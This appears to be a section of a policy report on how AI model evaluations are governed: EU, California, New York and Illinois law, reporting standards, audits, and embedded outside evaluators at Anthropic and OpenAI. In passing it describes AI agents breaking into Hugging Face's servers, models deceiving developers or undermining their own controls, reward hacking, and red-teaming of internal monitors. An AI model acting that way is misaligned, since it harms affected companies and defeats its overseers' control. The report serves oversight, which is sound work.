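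Independent outside evaluators must also test the model. A developer can skip this if it searched early and found nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. The other exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the old one on light benchmarks of general and dangerous abilities, apart from negligible differences, and have no other known feature that makes it materially riskier. This spares developers of weaker models the most demanding work, but if a benchmark is saturated, a model that needs the full assessment could qualify for the exemption.

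The report to the AI Office must include all results that help to explain the model's systemic risks, and describe the methods, scoring and elicitation behind them. For each relevant evaluation, it must include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs. Five samples show what the test looked like but are unlikely to reveal an uncommon fault, so the AI Office can ask for more.

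The public gets much less information. Signatories publish summaries of their framework and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", and may remove sensitive commercial information.

### Enforcement in the European Union

The duties in Article 55 took effect on 2 August 2025, but the AI Office had no formal power to enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

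The AI Office can demand documents from a developer. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can request access to the model through a programming interface or to its source code. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced a panel of 60 independent experts to support this work, and a secure channel through which people who work with developers can report violations.

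Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1% for refusing to hand over information or allow access, but the European Commission's *Article 101* page applies the 3% ceiling to those refusals too. A developer can be fined only if it broke the rules intentionally or negligently. Ignoring the Code is not an offence in itself, but a signatory that does so loses its simplest way of showing that it complies with the Act.

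The AI Office prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues and to use its formal powers if these fail. These dialogues may resolve honest disagreements about method faster than a legal case would. Whether the office can handle a dishonest developer depends partly on how many staff it has. Christoph describes the unit for models with systemic risk as small, and cites a recommendation to increase the staff supervising general-purpose models to at least 160 by 2030.

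### California's duty to publish a plan and follow it

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a foundation model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of the duties apply to "large" developers, those that together with their affiliates earned more than $500 million in the previous year.

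A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects. These include how it sets and assesses thresholds for dangerous abilities, uses outside evaluators, and manages the risks of using models internally. It must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

When the developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The public has no right to see the summaries sent to the office.

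SB 53 requires the framework to cover catastrophic risk, which the law defines narrowly. A single incident would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It would also have to involve a model providing expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading its developer's or user's control. A developer can therefore comply without ever testing for housing discrimination or bad medical advice.

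SB 53 requires developers to assess catastrophic risk but does not set a standard for the assessment. Suppose developer A's framework promises a multiple-choice biology exam before each release, while developer B's promises a study with human volunteers every six months. A runs its exam and publishes a summary. B runs an excellent study, but two months late. B has violated its own framework and could face a penalty, while A has complied, even though B knows far more about how dangerous its model is. Under the EU's Code, A would have to do more, because its exam would be poor evidence of external validity.

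The law therefore gives a cautious company a reason to promise little. It also makes breaking existing promises more serious. In 2024, when Anthropic finished a set of tests three days late, it only had to admit the delay. A similar lapse could now cost a large developer up to $1 million per violation, though a court would consider its severity. Only the state's attorney general can sue. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, although smaller ones must also report incidents and publish basic information about their models.

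Lawmakers had reasons not to prescribe tests. A test written into law in 2025 could well have been useless by the end of 2026. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy, with companies designing and disclosing their own practices and public bodies checking their claims.

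Publication can also shame a company into improving a weak plan, but it has had only modest success so far, judging by the low scores that Stelling and colleagues gave companies' published frameworks. Checking is limited too, since SB 53 gives no state agency the power to test a model. The law does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time.

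Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition leaves out many failures an evaluator would want to know about. If agents broke into another company's servers but physically hurt nobody, as happened at Hugging Face, the incident would qualify only if it caused catastrophic damage, or if the model deceived its developer to get around its controls in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count. The EU's Code, by contrast, gives signatories five days to report a model's involvement in a serious cybersecurity breach.

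### New York and Illinois

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the original version imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendment, which brought the law close to California's, on 27 March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

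New York's law differs from California's in two ways that affect evaluators. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that New York requires a developer's framework to describe in detail how it handles each risk, while California requires only a description of how it "approaches" the risk, so a vague plan is harder to defend in New York. New York developers must also report an incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing one has happened, instead of California's 15 days.

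The amendment also sets up a state office to oversee developers' transparency and reporting, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). But the final law left out the independent audits in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026).

Illinois adopted yearly audits for large developers in the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large developers have until 1 January 2028 to publish a framework and begin the audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

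An engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the text that one chamber passed to the other, would prohibit the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other. The auditor's fee could not depend on the result. The auditor would have to have access to all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted documents. The auditor's report would describe whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material departures and assess the company's internal controls. The developer would publish a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

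The law requires an audit of compliance, although commentators often call it an audit of AI models. The auditor need not run any tests. If developer A had promised only its biology exam, it would pass if the auditor confirmed that it ran the exam and published the result. The audit could still catch a company that skipped tests, tested the wrong version or misreported a score, which outsiders would struggle to detect from published summaries.

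Redactions may make the audit less useful to the state as well as to the public. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) finds no provision that explicitly entitles a state body to an unredacted copy, although the developer must keep one.

Sources disagree about the thresholds in New York's law. Levi and colleagues give them as 100 casualties and $100 million in computing costs, which match the bill the legislature passed in June 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the amended act's thresholds as closely matching those of the other two states, and the table follows that account.

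| | European Union | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models presumed to have systemic risk, from 10²⁵ calculations | Developers of models above 10²⁶ calculations; main duties above $500 million in revenue | Much the same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in the state | Much the same as California |
| What they evaluate | Four named risks and any other systemic risks they identify | Catastrophic risks | Catastrophic risks | Catastrophic risks |
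| When | Throughout; in full before release and after material changes | When their own framework requires it | When their own framework requires it | When their own framework requires it |
| Standard | State of the art; under the Code, valid and reproducible | Their own framework | Their own framework, in detail | Their own framework, with a yearly audit of compliance |
| What they publish | Summaries, where needed; the full report goes to the AI Office | Framework and summaries of assessments | Framework and transparency reports | As in California, plus a redacted audit report |
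| Incident reports | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

A company that trained a model with 3 × 10²⁵ calculations and sold it in the EU would have to meet the EU's standard, but none of the three state laws would apply. A company above every threshold could satisfy all three states with one framework, written to New York's level of detail and with Illinois's auditor in mind. Californians could read that same framework, which is partly why DLA Piper sees the state laws as an emerging national standard.

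The laws differ more in the penalties they set than in the duties they impose. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million penalty is 0.01% of revenue, less than a large evaluation might cost. Penalties for several violations would add up, and a lawsuit by an attorney general would bring bad publicity. But a state fine alone would not make skipping the tests more expensive than running them.

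### Voluntary commitments

The state laws grew out of promises companies had already made. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, promised the White House that they would have new systems tested internally and externally before release. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for severe risks. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

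These commitments carried no penalties, and the companies chose the tests and thresholds themselves. The White House accord of September 2026 is also voluntary. In SB 53, California lawmakers acknowledged that the major developers had made frameworks an industry practice, but found that not all developers reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. They therefore required publication.

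A voluntary promise can have legal consequences. US law forbids companies to deceive consumers, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces that law, so a developer that advertises a test it never ran takes a legal risk in any state. This law does not require a company to test if it makes no claims about testing.

### Proposals that are not yet law

The main federal proposal on outside audits is the "Great American AI Act". Two members of Congress, one from each party, released it for comment as a discussion draft, and as of July 2026 it had not been introduced as a bill. According to DLA Piper, the federal government would license and oversee independent verification organisations, and large developers would have to hire one to audit them. Virginia has enacted a more cautious measure, SB 384, which orders state officials to study whether such a system would work there.

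Licensing addresses a weakness in the Illinois approach, where the developer picks its own auditor and the law describes the necessary skills only in general terms. An auditor that passed everyone could lose its licence. But as with the Illinois audits, the effect would depend on whether auditors judged the tests or only checked whether the developer had followed its plan.

A federal law could also replace some of the state rules. Illinois acted despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers, and California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. Both states already allow federal incident-reporting rules to replace their own if the federal rules are at least roughly as strict. Under the engrossed Illinois bill, the federal rules must also require independent audits.

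## Reporting results and letting outsiders check them

Current laws give the public little more than summaries, so readers still depend on what developers choose to publish about their evaluations. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), proposes that evaluators be as transparent as possible by default, so that readers can judge an evaluation's quality and limits and other evaluators can repeat it where feasible.

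### What a report should contain

Suppose a developer reports that its new model "scored 41% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, below our level of concern". A fuller report might add that the model answered 107 of 260 questions correctly, that the 95% interval is 35% to 47%, and that the developer set the level of concern at 45% before the test. It might also disclose that the scoring program marked 18 answers wrong because the model reached its length limit before finishing them.

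These details make the result much less reassuring. The interval includes the level of concern, and the score would be 44% if the 18 unfinished answers were excluded. The developer's original sentence was accurate, but readers could not have found the problem from it.

Researchers have proposed several standards for reporting. STREAM, published in 2025, began with tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities. It asks developers to explain what each test measures, how they ran it and how the result affected their decisions. Evaluation Cards, the format that Reuel and colleagues derived from their review of 730 recommendations, applies to evaluations of every kind. Together with good experimental practice, these standards suggest that a report should answer the following questions:

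| Reader's question | What the report should state |
|---|---|
| What claim does the test support? | The construct, the decision at stake and what the test leaves out |
| What did the developer test? | The exact model version, its tools, and whether safeguards were on |
| How did it run the test? | Prompts, settings, number of attempts, and the elicitation methods it tried |
| How did it score the answers? | The scoring rule, the grader's version and its agreement with people |
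| Could the result be luck? | The number of items, an interval, and how many comparisons the developer made |
| Is the score high or low? | Human and earlier-model baselines, and any threshold set in advance |
| What went wrong? | Refusals, timeouts, faulty items, cheating, contamination and changes to the plan |
| What happened next? | The decision, and who made it |
| What is missing? | Results the developer withheld, and its reasons |

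A partly completed report is still useful. Reuel and colleagues made their format flexible because earlier forms and checklists took a lot of work and few people adopted them. They interviewed 12 evaluators, engineers and policy specialists to learn which gaps would stop them from using a result and which would only make it less helpful. In its guidance, UK AISI recommends report templates. It also asks evaluators to justify the inference when they use a result to support a claim about the real world, and to state how uncertain that inference is.

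### What developers publish in practice

Reuel and colleagues used their format to audit about 102,000 published results, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. They checked whether each record included the basic settings needed to repeat the test, such as temperature, prompt template and maximum answer length. At least one setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure. When a developer and an outsider had both reported the same test, outsiders supplied 16.6% of these settings and developers supplied none.

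The audit may overstate the problem because it relies on structured records contributed by 30 organisations, and could count a setting as missing when the developer had described it only in a paper's text. But a reader who has to search several documents for a setting such as temperature is not much better off than if it had not been reported.

An audit found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had a score from only one party, so few results have had a second check. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

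This does not mean half of all published scores are wrong, because two teams can get different scores by using different protocols, and people may be more likely to retest results that look doubtful. Readers could often tell these explanations apart if the reports included the settings.

Developers also disclose less about their models in general than they did in 2024. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which university researchers score developers out of 100, reported an average of 40, down from 58 the year before. The fall is partly due to changes in the index, because the researchers added new criteria and scored some companies for the first time, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI.

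### What a developer can reasonably withhold

Developers have good reasons to keep some information private. Published test items can end up in training data. A list of the biology questions a model answered correctly could show an attacker where the model would be most useful. Details of how a developer trains its models could help its competitors.

None of these reasons for withholding information applies to most of what readers need. A developer can publish the number of test items, the settings, the uncertainty interval and the grader's error rates without revealing any questions. If a red team finds a way around a model's safeguards, the developer can report how often the attack worked and how many hours it took to find, then describe the method after fixing the fault.

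Developers can also give outsiders some assurance about secret items. They can publish old items when they retire them, and let an outside evaluator read the current ones under a confidentiality agreement. They can also publish a hash of the file containing the items, a short string calculated from the file that would almost certainly change if anyone edited it. An evaluator who later sees the items can use the hash to confirm that the developer did not replace them with easier ones.

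Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, suggest giving the public a summary or a redacted report, and giving the full report to the company's board, its executives and, in some cases, regulators.

Claims of commercial secrecy are harder to judge, because the developer gains from defining secrecy broadly and outsiders cannot see what the developer has removed. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that outside evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can along with their conclusions. Cotra, who works at METR but wrote the essay in a personal capacity, gives three reasons. Companies learn about each other's safety methods mainly from public documents. Outside scientists, who gain less than company staff from faster progress, can help set standards only if they know the facts. And readers who can see the evidence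 can tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one.

Cotra acknowledges that full openness is not possible. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack explained its methods but did not include the prompts or code. Even so, Cotra thinks a careful reader could interpret the incident about as well as METR's own staff.

### Four forms of outside checking

| Form | Typical access | What it can find | Main weakness |
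|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a released model | The same as a customer's | Faults in the product, and scores nobody can repeat | Customers already have the model |
| Testing before release | A nearly finished model, sometimes without safeguards | Dangerous abilities and weak safeguards | Shows little about training or internal use |
| Audit | Private records, systems and staff | False claims and broken commitments | Needs claims precise enough to check |
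| Embedded assessment | Similar to an employee's | Unexpected problems in internal systems and practices | Depends on the company's cooperation |

Testing a released model is the most independent form of checking, because anyone can do it without the developer's permission, but it is also the shallowest. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely shows exactly how a company ran its tests, or whether it softened or withheld bad results.

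Before release, outside evaluators usually test a model through a programming interface. Evaluators with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs, while those with white-box access can also examine the model's weights and internal activity. This may help them find an ability that the model does not show in its answers. Even then, the developer can heavily influence when the tests happen, what they cover and what the evaluator may publish.

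Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version is not enough. Besides the problems of internal use and evaluation awareness, much of the risk depends on the developer's monitoring and procedures, which outsiders cannot learn about from the model's answers. Apollo Research evaluates AI models and has since become an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in this conclusion. However, the attack on Hugging Face supports it.

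#### Audits

Brundage and colleagues propose that independent experts with access to private information verify developers' claims about safety and security. These auditors would also compare each company's practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would do more than the auditors Illinois will require, who mainly have to check compliance.

The proposal covers four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by a model, poor information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Auditors would examine the whole company, because it can be unsafe even if each of its parts is safe. For example, a model might pass every test while the company gives it access to passwords it does not need.

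Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, based on how much confidence an audit justifies. At the lowest, AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly assess a particular system. At AAL-2, they use more private information, trust the company's statements less and look more broadly at the organisation. At AAL-4, they could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody can yet carry out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4. Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-1 the best of current practice and recommend it for all frontier developers, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

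An audit can also go out of date within days. Suppose auditors confirm that a developer monitors every agent its staff use, and the following week the developer introduces a new agent that it doesn't monitor. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list the conditions it depends on and to lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds.

Cotra doubts that audits can do much yet about the risk of losing control of AI, because companies' claims about it are too vague to prove or disprove and scientists have no settled way to measure it. Cotra would rather have outsiders investigate open questions and publish what they find. These problems are a good reason not to treat an audit as proof that a model will stay under control. Auditors can still check simpler claims, such as a developer's claim that it tested the version it released.

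#### Working inside the company

Embedded evaluators get access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, usually while working in its offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production. An evaluator on site can ask the engineer responsible about a surprising result. The company can also share sensitive material more safely there than by sending it elsewhere.

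The first two trials were small. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. They could not question the model involved or examine the relevant infrastructure data directly. The incident was also so large that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

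Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded evaluators examine, at a minimum, how the company monitors its internal agents, what those agents are allowed to do, and whether its models behave as intended. The evaluators should have the same access as employees who do similar work, and the company should explain any refusal of access. The evaluators should work at the company continuously and publish a detailed report at least every three months. The company could redact sensitive information but not criticism, and the evaluators would tell readers if a redaction affected their conclusions.

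The arrangement has drawbacks for the company. Evaluators may come across trade secrets that have nothing to do with their work, or find misconduct that exposes the company to lawsuits. Staff also have to spend time helping them. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising evaluators, vetting them and making them wait before they join a competitor. But supervision could discourage employees from speaking frankly.

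### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has reviewed Anthropic's work several times, with varying access and rights to publish. In May 2026, METR (2026) published its review of the part of the February Risk Report in which Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied partly on a survey about how people inside the company used the model. METR found that the survey was too small and its answer options too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one.

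METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It agreed because of other evidence about the model, including METR's own tests. A reader who checked only whether METR accepted the conclusion would have missed how poorly the report supported it.

METR's staff saw only the internal version of the August report when writing *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic had the right to redact or block the review. It did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions after receiving the company's comments. Still, readers cannot know whether the reviewers would have been harsher if Anthropic had not had a veto.

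On 15 October, Anthropic announced better terms for outside evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, so it will give evaluators deep access and let them share evidence and conclusions. It has begun giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. It also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR team has six members, who use Anthropic's equipment and offices. Anthropic can still require some redactions, but Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company has no veto over what METR publishes.

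#### The speed of AI research

METR had already started a larger investigation by then. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI speeds up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing and staffing.

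METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

The main public evidence is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Anthropic's models improved on it 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggested that the difference could arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

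Readers who see only these figures could reasonably believe that the acceleration was either small or very large. METR had stronger evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying that it could speed up other developers. Anthropic was allowed to remove any information that was not already public. METR kept the right to say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, so readers know that the published case is incomplete.

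#### What the August report left out

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) compares what Anthropic told the public in August with what it wrote privately. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

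*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the wording of the report's public and private versions. According to the public version, AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

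The public statement fairly summarized Anthropic's best guess, but it omitted how close that guess was to two and how uncertain the company was. It therefore understated how much AI might already be speeding up the company's research. Including an interval would have corrected this in a few words. Only someone who had read both versions could have found the problem, which is strong evidence that access to private documents adds something public reports cannot.

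### OpenAI's four pilots

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that outside evaluators would get employee-level access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each evaluator works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication.

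The individual pilots are narrower than the September promise suggested. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests after post-training, to see how well they capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for models' attempts to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. The team will examine whether training rewards such attempts, whether tests can provoke them, whether they happen during internal use, and whether the model's reasoning would reveal them.

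| | Charnock and colleagues' recommendation | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI's pilots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Equal to staff doing similar work | Similar to an employee's | Within an agreed scope |
| Duration | Continuous | Ongoing, according to Anthropic's chief executive | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo Research |
| Publication | Detailed reports at least every three months | METR publishes, with no veto | Evaluators publish, but OpenAI can request delays |
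| Redaction | Narrow, with a note if it affects the conclusions | Anthropic can require some redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information |

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found that the programme appeared much more restrictive than Altman had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but likewise regards the pilots as a retreat from the promise, unless they turn out to be a first step towards it.

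A narrow pilot can still produce good work, provided readers know how narrow it is. Apollo Research insisted on the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its assessment. If Apollo lacked that right, OpenAI could truthfully say that outsiders had examined its models, and readers might assume the examination was much broader than it was.

### Objections to relying on outside evaluators

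Outside evaluators exist partly because developers have a conflict of interest in judging their own models. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic to solve this problem. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if it had to meet accountants' independence rules.

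METR has published findings that embarrassed Anthropic, which is evidence against the strongest form of this criticism. But reviewers with friends at a company might ask softer questions without realising it, and nobody would know which questions they had left out. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people who move between evaluators and developers, in either direction. Apollo Research has a different kind of tie to OpenAI, because it has worked with the company to test its methods for preventing deception. That experience will help Apollo's evaluators, but they may find it harder to criticise methods they helped to develop or test.

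Payment can create a similar problem. An audit firm paid equally by five developers would lose a fifth of its income if one left after a critical report. Developers could also look for the most lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial relationships and use standard contracts, and call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. One option would be for every developer to pay into a common fund and for an independent body to choose the auditor.

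METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November report, though it accepted free use of the company's models, mostly to analyse data. An evaluator that refuses fees doesn't depend on developers for income, but it needs donations instead, which limits how many people it can hire.

Staffing may be the most immediate constraint. METR's work on the November report took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks. That was enough to produce an estimate but not to check everything Anthropic said. Putting teams of six in the five leading companies would take 30 specialists with skills that the companies also want and can pay more for.

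Hiring quickly could lower standards. EconoTimes quotes Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy and a co-author of *Evaluation Cards*, as saying that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Some rules are starting to appear. SecureBio follows published principles that build on a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop on how qualified and independent the evaluators required by the EU's Code should be. Brundage and colleagues also propose accrediting auditors and creating a body to check their work, as the United States does for auditors of public companies.

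The work so far is also narrow. METR and Apollo Research concentrate on dangerous abilities, automated research and loss of control. Those subjects deserve attention but, like the catastrophic risks in California's law, they don't include discrimination or bad medical advice. Charnock and colleagues started with internal AI use and want assessments to expand. Until that happens, other evaluators will have to test for such ordinary harms, mostly from outside.

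Gyges's remaining objection is that METR lacks authority over Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors have the power of the state behind them. Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. The attention this would attract gives METR some influence, but METR cannot force the company to fix a problem or hand over a document. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators take serious concerns to the company's board, and eventually to a government body if the board does not act.

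Outsiders can currently demand little from developers, as a dispute in the British Parliament shows. On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full version of METR's report on research speed. The company's head for the UK and Ireland refused. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) told the committee on 4 December that the missing information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that leaving it out made METR's work hard for others to verify.

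Byrne (2026) replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December and arguing that a reason not to publish the material doesn't justify withholding it from a committee that would keep it confidential. Anthropic could answer that every additional reader makes a leak more likely, but it has already shown the evidence to METR. The question is therefore whether elected representatives should have to rely on a private organisation's reading of evidence they cannot see. In the United States, Congress could settle a similar dispute with a subpoena, as Mowshowitz (2026) urges it to do in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.
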